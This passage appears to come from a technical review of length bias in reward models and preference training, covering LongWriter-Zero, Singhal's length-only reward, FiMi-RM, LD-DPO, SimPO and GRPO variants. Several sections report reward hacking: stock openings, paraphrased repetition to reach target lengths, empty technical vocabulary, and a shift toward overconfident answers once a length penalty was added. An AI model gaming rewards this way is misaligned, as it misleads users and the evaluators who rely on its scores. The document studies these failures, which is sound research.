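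The team trained the SFT versions on LongWriter-6k and ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. It concluded that reinforcement learning consistently does better than SFT, but the table supports this only for the versions that plan. Without planning, the reinforcement learning version was rated 668, almost 300 points below the SFT version of the same pretrained model. None of the SFT versions planned, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage comes from reinforcement learning or from planning.

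The researchers also report that the final model leads SFT by 0.61 points on WritingBench, but only the final model had further pretraining. When neither model has it, the lead shrinks to 0.04 points on WritingBench but is still 257 points on Arena-Write.

The whole procedure also worked on a model with 14 billion parameters. The trained model scored 8.49 on WritingBench and had an Arena-Write rating of 1,198, compared with 7.60 and 744 for the ordinary chat model of that size. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on having 32 billion parameters. It is only weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning works better than SFT for long texts, because the 14B chat model wasn't trained on LongWriter-6k.

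On LongBench-Write, LongWriter-Zero scored 84.2 for length and 88.4 for quality. LongWriter-9B-DPO, which has less than a third as many parameters, scored 82.6 and 85.4. The gain on this benchmark is much smaller than one would expect from Arena-Write, where LongWriter-8B's rating was only 457.

### Rewards and ratings from one model family

The writing reward model was trained starting from Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the judge on Arena-Write. WritingBench's critic is a smaller Qwen2.5 model. As with SH-PRM, the policy could learn a style that its evaluators overrate and score higher without writing better. This could affect the comparison with SFT in particular, since SFT doesn't train a model to get high scores from a Qwen2.5 reward model.

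As a check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare LongWriter-Zero with six leading models on about 200 real requests. They showed GPT-4.1 each pair of texts in both orders and excluded competitors from OpenAI, its developer. LongWriter-Zero's win rates ranged from above 62% to 98.2%, so it is unlikely that only Qwen models prefer its texts.

GPT-4.1 could still share other biases with Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers gave it the evaluation instructions they had written for Arena-Write, whose criteria include sufficient "depth, length, and detail" and allow repetition if it is properly justified. They didn't adjust the results for answer length. The requests also came from the same two chat logs as the training prompts, so the test does not show how LongWriter-Zero handles unfamiliar kinds of requests.

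Three people with undergraduate degrees compared LongWriter-Zero with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, two much larger models. They chose ties more often than GPT-4.1 did as a judge, which lowered the win rates, but they still preferred LongWriter-Zero overall. The paper shows the results only as charts and reports no figures for how much the three agreed.

This is the best evidence that readers liked the finished model's writing. But the human raters did not compare it with the SFT model or with the versions that lacked planning or further pretraining, so the increases from 668 to 1,221 and 1,447 on Arena-Write still depend on Qwen2.5-72B's judgments.

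The ratings also need some caution. The researchers say the final rating corresponds to a win rate of nearly 80% against models such as DeepSeek-R1, but a lead of 104 points over DeepSeek-R1, which is rated 1,343, would normally mean about 65%. The first version of *LongWriter-Zero* gives Qwen3-235B-A22B two different ratings, 1,343 in the table and 1,232 in a chart.

### Openings, repetition and impressive vocabulary

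The researchers saw three kinds of reward hacking during training. The model began texts with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", which reliably earned good writing scores. It repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length. It also used sophisticated terms where they added no meaning. The first version of the paper gives "quantum entanglement" and "neural manifold" as examples of terms that the writing reward model overvalued.

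GRPO reinforces every token of a text that scores well, so a stock opening can spread even if it isn't the reason for the score. A KL penalty would have discouraged drift towards a few fixed phrases, but the team had removed it. The incentive for repetition is more direct, because a paraphrased passage adds to the word count and a check for copied wording can miss it.

The team responded with stricter format checks and a multi-stage repetition detector that also looks for repeated patterns. It reports that these measures greatly reduced the most common hacks, but gives no before-and-after rates. Slightly reworded repetition remained harder to detect. These checks also could not directly recognise stock openings or empty technical terms, because the writing reward itself was biased towards them.

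Three sample answers in the paper show how hard such hacks are to identify. LongWriter-Zero opens a Chinese piece about a society of cats with the first light of dawn. DeepSeek-R1's answer to the same request also opens with dawn, so a formulaic opening does not prove reward hacking. Language models may share a stock of openings, which a reward can reinforce.

Another sample, written for a user who asked for a 400-word ghost story with clear logic, has a plainer fault. LongWriter-Zero's plan includes a check for logical inconsistencies, but the story still contains one. The narrator remembers his mother rocking him to sleep, yet she turns out to have died giving birth to him. One story can't show how often such contradictions occur, but the researchers chose this one as an example of the model's work.

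### Repetition in an independent test

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) tested LongWriter-Zero on 180 requests for stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words. In a typical output, 58% of the lines were exact copies of earlier ones. The model wrote a median of 10,990 words when asked for 2,000 to 3,000, and 10,863 when asked for 8,000 to 12,000.

GPT-5.4 rated the stories on a scale that subtracts points for faults. LongWriter-Zero averaged −27.1, compared with −2.0 for the much smaller LongWriter-8B and 68.7 for the human-written originals. LongWriter-Zero lost more points for drift and bloat than for any other faults. Its average was 10.4 for the shortest requests and −41.2 for the longest.

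The researchers give several reasons not to generalise from this. The prompts were for short fiction and differed in style from LongWriter-Zero's training prompts, and the judge was also different. They measured far less repetition on WritingBench and LongBench-Write, where the outputs averaged 2,500 to 3,400 words. The repetition score, which combines repeated phrases and lines, was 0.107 and 0.127 on these benchmarks, compared with 0.694 on the stories.

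With M at 12,000, an 11,000-word text would earn a length reward of only 0.11 when a user wants 3,000 words, so the reward doesn't directly encourage the model to write that much. The length may instead be nearly constant because the model got stuck in loops and continued until it reached a token limit. Training for length could have made such loops more likely, but showing this would require a version of the model trained without the length reward.

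### Later reward designs

Rajendhran and colleagues designed their own reward to discourage padding. An LLM judge rates each story, and the reward multiplies this rating by a factor that shrinks as repetition increases. It then subtracts penalties for repetition and for lengths outside a set range, which is 2,550 to 3,750 words for a 3,000-word request. A story with a repetition score of 0.694 would keep only 13% of its rating, which is at most 1, and lose another 1.04 points, so its reward would be negative whatever its rating. Another factor lowers the reward for short texts, which the judge had overrated because they contained fewer sentences in which it could find faults.

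They trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward on stories of up to 4,000 words, and added a human-written story to each GRPO group as a high-scoring example. The average rating rose from 18.5 to 52.1. GRPO without the human stories reached 49.7, so most of the gain did not depend on them. Repetition almost disappeared. When asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, however, the model wrote only 72% of the requested length on average. Two human annotators preferred its texts to the original model's in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. They trained each version only once.

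Other successors replace the general writing score with more specific criteria. *ACE-RL* (2025) pairs each of 32,000 instructions with a length requirement and a checklist that averages five or six items. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), which reuses Arena-Write, describes LongWriter-Zero's reward as coarse-grained. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.871 on WritingBench, compared with 0.802 for LongWriter-Zero. The smaller-output model also did better on *HelloBench*, where its answers averaged 1,835 words against LongWriter-Zero's 2,712, although LongWriter-Zero remained better at answering open questions.

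More specific criteria don't remove the incentive to repeat. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a small model on rubric scores raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58. A method that combined a training curriculum with comparisons between pairs of stories lowered it to 7.52.

LongWriter-Zero's team had to work out which reward hacks to penalise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a procedure that adds penalties during training as new hacks appear. In a run on creative writing, it added a penalty at step 45 for stories of more than 2,500 words that continued through repeated epilogues, another at step 50 for sentimental endings that restated the story's themes, and a third at step 55 for characters who delivered long philosophical lectures.

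## The experiment that used length as the only reward

LongWriter-Zero combined its length reward with two others, so its results can't show what a length reward does alone. Singhal and colleagues tested a length-only reward in October 2023, with much shorter answers. Chat models' answers kept getting longer during reinforcement learning, and most researchers had dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal's team wanted to know how much of the apparent improvement was due to length.

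The team started from versions of Llama-7B that had already been through SFT, and trained reward models on three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT has 19,600 examples in which people compared answers to general questions. The answers average 169 tokens.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The answer with more upvotes counts as the better one, and the average is 236 tokens.
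- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, averaging 45 tokens. A language model wrote both replies, one of them under instructions to be unhelpful.

PPO with these reward models raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The software cut answers off at about 256 tokens, so nearly every Stack answer must have reached this limit, and several of the published samples end mid-sentence.

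AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which are built on OpenAI's models, also preferred the answers of the models trained with the length-only reward to the SFT models' answers, in 58% of comparisons on WebGPT and Stack and 63% on RLCD.

### Comparing answers of similar length

The reward models gave longer answers higher scores, so PPO could raise the average reward just by making answers longer. To measure how much of the gain came from other changes, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. They then averaged these changes, weighted by the number of answers in each band, to get the gain that length does not explain.

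Suppose there are only two bands, and training changes how many of 100 answers fall into each:

| Length | Reward | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
| 200–219 tokens | 1.0 | 20 | 80 |
| Average reward | | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The average reward rises by 0.48, although the reward within each band has not improved. If training had also raised the reward in both bands by 0.05, the total gain would be 0.53, and length would explain all but 9% of it.

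In the real data, this share was 2% on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The researchers suggest that Stack's share was larger because its answers started close to the cap and had little room to grow.

The 2% figure is uncertain because the answers from before and after training on WebGPT and Stack hardly overlapped in length, which left few to compare within a length band. The team repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as high, which kept the WebGPT answers much shorter. The share of the gain that length didn't explain was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still explained most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. All these figures describe the reward models' scores and don't show whether the longer answers deserved higher ones.

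### A reward that ignores the words

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns a reward of 1, and answers of 78 and 234 tokens both earn 0.5. The reward doesn't depend on the question or on whether the answer is true. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Training on WebGPT also capped answers at 156 tokens, so every additional token raised the reward.

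The table gives the average number of tokens and the win rate against the SFT model. "Longest of eight" means the SFT model wrote eight answers and software picked the longest, with no further training.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 / 50% | 203 / 50% | 59 / 50% |
| PPO with a reward model | 230 / 58% | 257 / 58% | 94 / 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 118 / 56% | 252 / 59% | 98 / 64% |
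| Length reward, no KL penalty | 167 / 53% | 248 / 58% | 163 / 51% |
| Longest of eight | 141 / 48% | 249 / 57% | 117 / 52% |

The length reward did about as well as the reward models on all three datasets. With 500 test prompts per dataset, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences of one or two points between the methods could be due to chance.

One explanation is that the policies had learned little from the reward models beyond writing more. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge another, that the simulated annotators may have favoured longer answers. But a simple preference for length can't fully explain the results on WebGPT, where answers from the policy trained with the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%.

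### Why picking the longest answer did worse

Picking the longest of eight answers helped on Stack but made no significant difference on WebGPT or RLCD. A likely reason is that an answer can be the longest only because the model digressed or missed a good place to stop. Training, by contrast, can change how the model generally develops its answers.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped. The penalty lowers the reward for repetitive or strange text, so the policy has to find more natural ways to write at length, such as adding description. Removing the penalty made answers longer on WebGPT and RLCD, but they won less often, which fits this idea. On Stack, removing it made almost no difference.

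But staying close to the original model was not enough by itself. Picking the longest of eight answers also stays close to it, yet gave worse results. Picking one answer out of eight can make any answer at most eight times as probable as before. The logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so with β at 0.04 the penalty would be at most 0.08 points.

The theory also only partly explains why the length reward worked. The ideal policy in the derivation of DPO scales each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). If r depends only on length, two equally long answers to the same prompt get the same factor, so the better one becomes no more likely relative to the worse. The ideal policy would therefore write longer answers, but its answers of any given length would be no better than before.

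PPO evidently stopped well short of that ideal. On WebGPT, the formula would multiply the probability of a 156-token answer, relative to a 100-token one, by about 8,000, yet the average length reached only 118 tokens. Any improvement at a given length must have come from something the policy learned during training, perhaps a less random choice of words, but the experiment doesn't identify what it was.

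### What the fixes cost

Singhal and colleagues first tried to limit length during PPO. They raised the KL penalty, subtracted points for length, replaced overlong answers with others from the same batch, and normalised the rewards with a running mean and standard deviation. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and replacing overlong answers worked only on WebGPT. In the other runs, the reward failed to rise. In every run that worked, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was lower than with ordinary PPO.

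Normalising the rewards gave the most encouraging result. On WebGPT, it reduced the average answer from 230 tokens with ordinary PPO to 128. The simulated annotators still preferred the shorter answers in 49% of direct comparisons, so the extra length apparently made no difference to them. On RLCD, however, the same change lowered the win rate to 41%.

The team also changed the preference data. One method balanced the pairs by length, much as Hou and colleagues later did. Another added mismatched pairs, in which the rejected answer to a question is labeled better than an answer to a different question. These pairs reward relevance and don't target length directly. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

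| Preference data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% / 0.72 | 70.0% / 0.55 | 80.0% / 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6% / −0.13 | 61.9% / −0.09 | 73.1% / 0.62 |
| With mismatched pairs | 62.5% / 0.35 | 72.6% / 0.37 | 80.0% / 0.43 |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model little better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons.

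Mismatched pairs lowered the correlation without reducing accuracy. PPO with these reward models still produced longer answers than the SFT models, and it won 49%, 58% and 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on the three datasets.

The original data favored longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right for 56% of the WebGPT pairs, 60% of the Stack pairs and 63% of the RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models through training and found that their confidence stayed low on most pairs. It was high mainly where the longer answer was the right one, and most of the high-confidence mistakes also came from choosing the longer answer. The models seem to have relied on length because they could learn little else from the data. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate.

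Another test suggests that the answers grew longer because of the reward models rather than PPO. The team trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers, which can be as short as a refusal. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with this model did not lengthen the answers.

### Learning the shape of the bias

Later methods try to remove the effect of length while training the reward model. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a much smaller one. They added noise to the small model's input to obscure the meaning of the text, so that the model would learn mainly from length. The two models predicted human preferences jointly, and the researchers then discarded the small one along with the bias it had absorbed. In one comparison, PPO with the remaining model produced answers 15% shorter than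 ordinary PPO, though still 14% longer than the SFT model's. Human annotators preferred the method to ordinary PPO, with a score of 57% when ties counted as half a win.

A simpler correction subtracts a fixed number of points per token, which assumes that the bias is a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let a small network learn the shape instead. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

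1. Train an ordinary reward model, including whatever length bias it picks up.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward from the answer's length alone.
3. Continue training the reward model with an added cost for agreeing with that prediction.

The loss in the third stage is:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + | correlation between r and f(length) |

Here f is the small network. The two models take turns training, eight steps each, so that f can follow the bias as it changes. The curve f learned rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that suited the steep part would therefore be too harsh on longer answers.

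Zhao and colleagues tested FiMi-RM on pairs from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, where people had preferred the longer answer 58% of the time. An ordinary reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B scored the preferred answer higher in 80.7% of pairs where it was the longer one, but in only 56.9% where it was the shorter one. With FiMi-RM, the figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

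They also used each reward model to label preference pairs for DPO. Replacing the ordinary reward model with FiMi-RM shortened the policy's average answer from 254 tokens to 174. Its win rate against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4 and statistically adjusted for length, rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. With a fixed penalty per token, the answers averaged 227 tokens and the adjusted win rate was 57.7%.

The small network can't separate a bias from a good reason to prefer longer answers. If answers below 100 tokens are often incomplete, some of the curve's steep rise is justified, but FiMi-RM removes it anyway. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may really prefer more detail.

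Causal methods face the same difficulty. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from the ideal that changing only an answer's length should leave its reward unchanged. Pairs of answers that differ only in length are hard to produce, so they instead require reward and length to be statistically independent, a weaker condition that follows from the ideal under their causal assumptions. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions.

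A reward model can meet this condition and still score individual answers unfairly because of their length. The condition can also be too strict, because the longer answers in a dataset may be better. A second version of the method compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers. If preferred answers are longer on average, the penalty then doesn't treat the whole difference as bias.

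Some corrections for length bias achieve little. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and the scores of an ordinary reward model. The paper's own method had the lowest correlation of those compared, but it was still 0.468.

### Do newer reward models prefer short answers?

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong solution, a concise correct one and a padded version of the correct one, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

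| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long, but when the correct one was much longer, it usually chose that one. The four newer models showed the opposite bias on this test. They chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was padded.

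The test doesn't show that newer models prefer short answers in general. The longer solutions came from an instruction to make the text two or three times as long, and a good judge might mark down this padding, but not enough to score a correct solution below a wrong one. On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, the newer models' rewards still rose with length, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa.

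Those correlations combine answers to different prompts, and some prompts may lead to answers that are both longer and better. Reinforcement learning depends more on how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and found an average absolute correlation of only 0.10 across the five models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The two studies used different prompts and models, but the preference for longer answers seems to have become much weaker.

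Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers who overcorrected when they filtered their preference data to remove the old bias. That is plausible, but confirming it would require training the same reward models on unfiltered data. They also found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates padded solutions from concise ones, and removed it. The AllenAI model then chose the padded correct solution 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, while its accuracy on concise solutions stayed about the same. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which suggests that it had been choosing those solutions for their length.

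### When a correction creates another problem

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested an earlier correction for length bias, which fits a curve to reward and length across many prompts. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction, a bias that a check of the overall figure alone would have missed.

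They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted points for every token. With the largest penalty, the average answer length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged. They ran every setting with four random seeds, so the penalty is very likely the cause.

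Lamparth and colleagues argue that once the model could no longer gain reward through length, it exploited the reward model's bias toward confident answers instead. Cutting expressions of doubt makes an answer shorter and more confident. But the loss of accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence, and part of that loss may have a simpler cause, such as the model leaving out useful intermediate steps.

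Training can raise a model's benchmark score without making its answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO increased the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that rescaled rewards to take length into account kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

### From 256 tokens to 10,000 words

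A text of 10,000 words has about 13,000 tokens, roughly fifty times the cap in Singhal's experiment. The high win rates of the length reward may not carry over to texts this long. Adding a sentence to a 100-token answer can supply a missing reason or example, but lengthening a text that already covers its subject may only add padding. FiMi-RM's curve can't be relied on at this length either, because the network learned it from short chat answers and would have to extrapolate.

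The KL penalty may also give less protection in a long text, and it does little to restrain length itself. In the earlier example, texts became five times as long when the chance of stopping fell from 1% to 0.2% per sentence. With β at 0.04, the average penalty for that drop is only about 0.1 points if nothing else changes.

The penalty also doesn't reliably prevent repetition. Singhal and colleagues assumed that repetitive text would be improbable under the original model, and the first repetition may well be. But Yan and colleagues found that each repetition makes another more likely. Once a long text has begun to loop, the original model also assigns a high probability to the loop continuing, so the penalty for continuing is close to zero.

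Correcting for length bias causes a different problem when users ask for a particular length. If someone requests 10,000 words, an answer of 8,000 is usually better than an equally well-written answer of 2,000. In a dataset of such requests, where most answers are too short, longer answers deserve higher rewards. A method that makes reward independent of length would remove this legitimate difference as if it were bias.

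## How the DPO and GRPO losses change response length

DPO can lengthen answers far more than the preference data would suggest, and it has no separate reward model that developers could correct for length bias. Park and colleagues showed this lengthening in March 2024 with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In their dialogue data, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but after DPO the model's answers were about twice as long. The same happened with summaries of Reddit posts, where the preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2.

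### How a slight preference can double the length

A rough calculation shows how such a small difference could have such a large effect. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the original model has a constant 1 in 80 chance of stopping after each token, so its answers average 80 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average to 160. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy halves it if the reward rises by 0.06 points per 100 tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer of two answers 100 tokens apart then wins 51.6% of the time. With β at 0.5, the longer answer would have to win 58% of the time to produce the same doubling.

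The calculation is idealised, but it agrees with one of Park's findings, that answers were longer when β was lower.

Park and colleagues also examined DPO's implicit reward, β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained models wrote. They conclude that DPO policies exploit their implicit reward on unfamiliar text, as ordinary policies exploit a reward model. But part of this correlation probably arises because the tokens that a trained policy chooses are, on average, more probable under that policy than under the original model. The implicit reward therefore tends to grow with every token, even if the policy has no preference for length.

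### Adding length to the DPO loss

To correct the problem, Park and colleagues subtract α points per token from the quantity that the policy maximises:

r(x, y) − α · |y| − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Solving for the reward, as in ordinary DPO, now gives:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x) + α · |y|

The term with Z(x) cancels as before, but the lengths remain:

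loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) + α · ( |y⁺| − |y⁻| ) )

If z is everything inside the outer brackets, the pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−z). At the start of training both logarithms are zero, so ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.50. With α at 0.01, if the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the length term adds 1 to z and the weight falls to 0.27. If the lengths are swapped, the term subtracts 1 and the weight rises to 0.73.

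The effect lasts beyond the first step. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight falls to 0.05 once the preferred answer's implicit reward is 2.9 points higher than the rejected one's. With the length term, the weight falls to 0.05 at a lead of 1.9 points if the preferred answer is longer and 3.9 points if it is shorter.

Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the dataset. At the same β, the length term made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. Among models whose answers had the same average length, those with the length term and a low β had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than those trained by ordinary DPO with β at 0.5. These models differed in β as well as the length term, so the results show that a length penalty is a better way to keep answers short than a high β, which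 also restricts every other change to the model.

On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer. With the length term, the win rate rose throughout two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. The researchers suggest that ordinary DPO learns length first and then fails to learn subtler features. They tested only one model size. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, which makes the success of the shorter ones more convincing.

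### LD-DPO and the tokens beyond the shorter answer

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trace the problem to the DPO loss. They find that the loss's sensitivity to a change in an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. A longer answer usually has a much lower probability because more token probabilities, each below 1, are multiplied together. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 200-token answer is about 10³⁰ times as probable as a 300-token one. They argue that DPO therefore mainly changes the probability of the longer answer, raising it if that answer is preferred and lowering it if it is rejected. Lowering it doesn't necessarily make the shorter, preferred answer more likely.

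This argument is incomplete because training changes the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. A long answer's tiny probability also changes by a tiny amount when the parameters change, and the two effects cancel. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives the gradient of DPO in terms of the parameters, in which the log-probabilities of both answers have the same weight. Length still matters because the log-probability of a longer answer is a sum over more tokens.

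The correction in LD-DPO reduces that effect. It gives full weight to tokens up to the length of the shorter answer and a weight w between 0 and 1 to the rest of the longer one. For answers of 300 and 200 tokens, the longer one's log-probability becomes:

sum of log p over tokens 1 to 200 + w · (sum of log p over tokens 201 to 300)

This is ordinary DPO when w is 1, and the last 100 tokens have no influence when w is 0. The best values of w for three chat models were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. None was 0, which suggests that the extra text contains some of what people prefer.

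On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full method cut the average answer from 393 tokens to 308. Applying it only to preferred answers gave 352 tokens, and applying it only to rejected answers gave 351. The last result is hard to explain, because one might expect reducing the pressure against long rejected answers to make the output longer. The researchers suggest that this reduction redirects training towards the shorter preferred answers, but they did not test this separately.

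### Dividing by length in SimPO

SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward and does without the original model:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β / |y⁻|) · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Suppose every token in both answers has a log-probability of −1. If the score is the sum of the log-probabilities, a 300-token preferred answer scores −300 and a 200-token rejected answer scores −200, so training has to make the longer answer's tokens much more probable before it ranks first. If the score is the average, both answers start at −1.

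When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model wrote long, repetitive texts, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.34 with the division, 0.82 without it, and 0.59 for DPO. DPO has some protection because it divides by the original model's probability, which also shrinks with length, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO needs to divide by length too.

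SimPO doesn't always shorten answers either. In Meng's tests on AlpacaEval 2, its answers were shorter than DPO's for one of four models and up to 26% longer for the others. In Liu, Bai and colleagues' tests, SimPO's answers were shorter for all six models. The table shows three of those six, with the average answer length in tokens and the length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, pretrained | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
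|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 167 / 8.4% | 326 / 38.3% | 373 / 34.1% |
| DPO | 235 / 12.6% | 393 / 40.2% | 437 / 35.6% |
| DPO with length term | 155 / 12.2% | 318 / 41.1% | 365 / 38.9% |
| SimPO | 194 / 10.0% | 374 / 39.1% | 430 / 35.1% |
| LD-DPO | 144 / 16.8% | 308 / 44.0% | 356 / 40.9% |

The pretrained model went through SFT first. LD-DPO had the highest win rate on all six models, and its answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's, close to the 10% to 40% in the paper's abstract. But Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of w and picked a different one for each model, while they kept one setting for SimPO and one for DPO with the length term across all models. Meng and colleagues had found careful tuning crucial, and SimPO beat DPO on all four models in their experiments. LD-DPO's shorter answers are well established, but the uneven tuning makes its lead over the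 other corrections less certain.

### What GRPO's division does to long bad answers

GRPO also divides by length, for a different reason. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, averages over the tokens of each answer and then averages over the answers in the group. With G answers, and leaving out the limits on how far one update can go, each token in answer i has a weight of:

Aᵢ / (G · |yᵢ|)

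Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that wrong answers grow longer because GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −1, and one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, each token in the short answer gets ten times the penalty of a token in the long one. The policy therefore learns to avoid short wrong answers more than long ones. For correct answers the division favors shorter responses, because each token in a short answer gets more reinforcement.

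Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by answer length, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. They compared the two methods on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. Because it removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't show that the division by answer length caused the whole difference. They also found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

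The effect may be small early in training. *R²PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct answers stayed at about 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) also describes the bias as minor in ordinary GRPO, where good and bad answers roughly balance.

They found a larger, opposite effect in GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. These limits exclude more bad answers than good ones, so the remaining updates come mostly from good answers, where dividing the loss by length favours short ones. In one of their experiments, the output steadily shrank. Multiplying each answer's loss by its length removed the bias. Average answers grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014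 in a larger one, and average accuracy on mathematics rose by 4 and 12 points respectively. Extra tokens in mathematics can be useful working, so the result doesn't show that longer prose would also be better.

### DAPO's token average and overlong penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages the loss over all the tokens in the group, whereas GRPO averages within each answer first. Its developers had seen gibberish and repeated words in very long answers, which GRPO's method penalised too weakly. The table shows the weights, before they are multiplied by the advantage, for a group with one answer of 500 tokens and one of 5,000. The constant in the last row is 5,000 tokens.

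| Averaging | Each token, short answer | Each token, long answer | Long answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer (GRPO) | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 | 50% |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | 1/5,500 | 1/5,500 | 91% |
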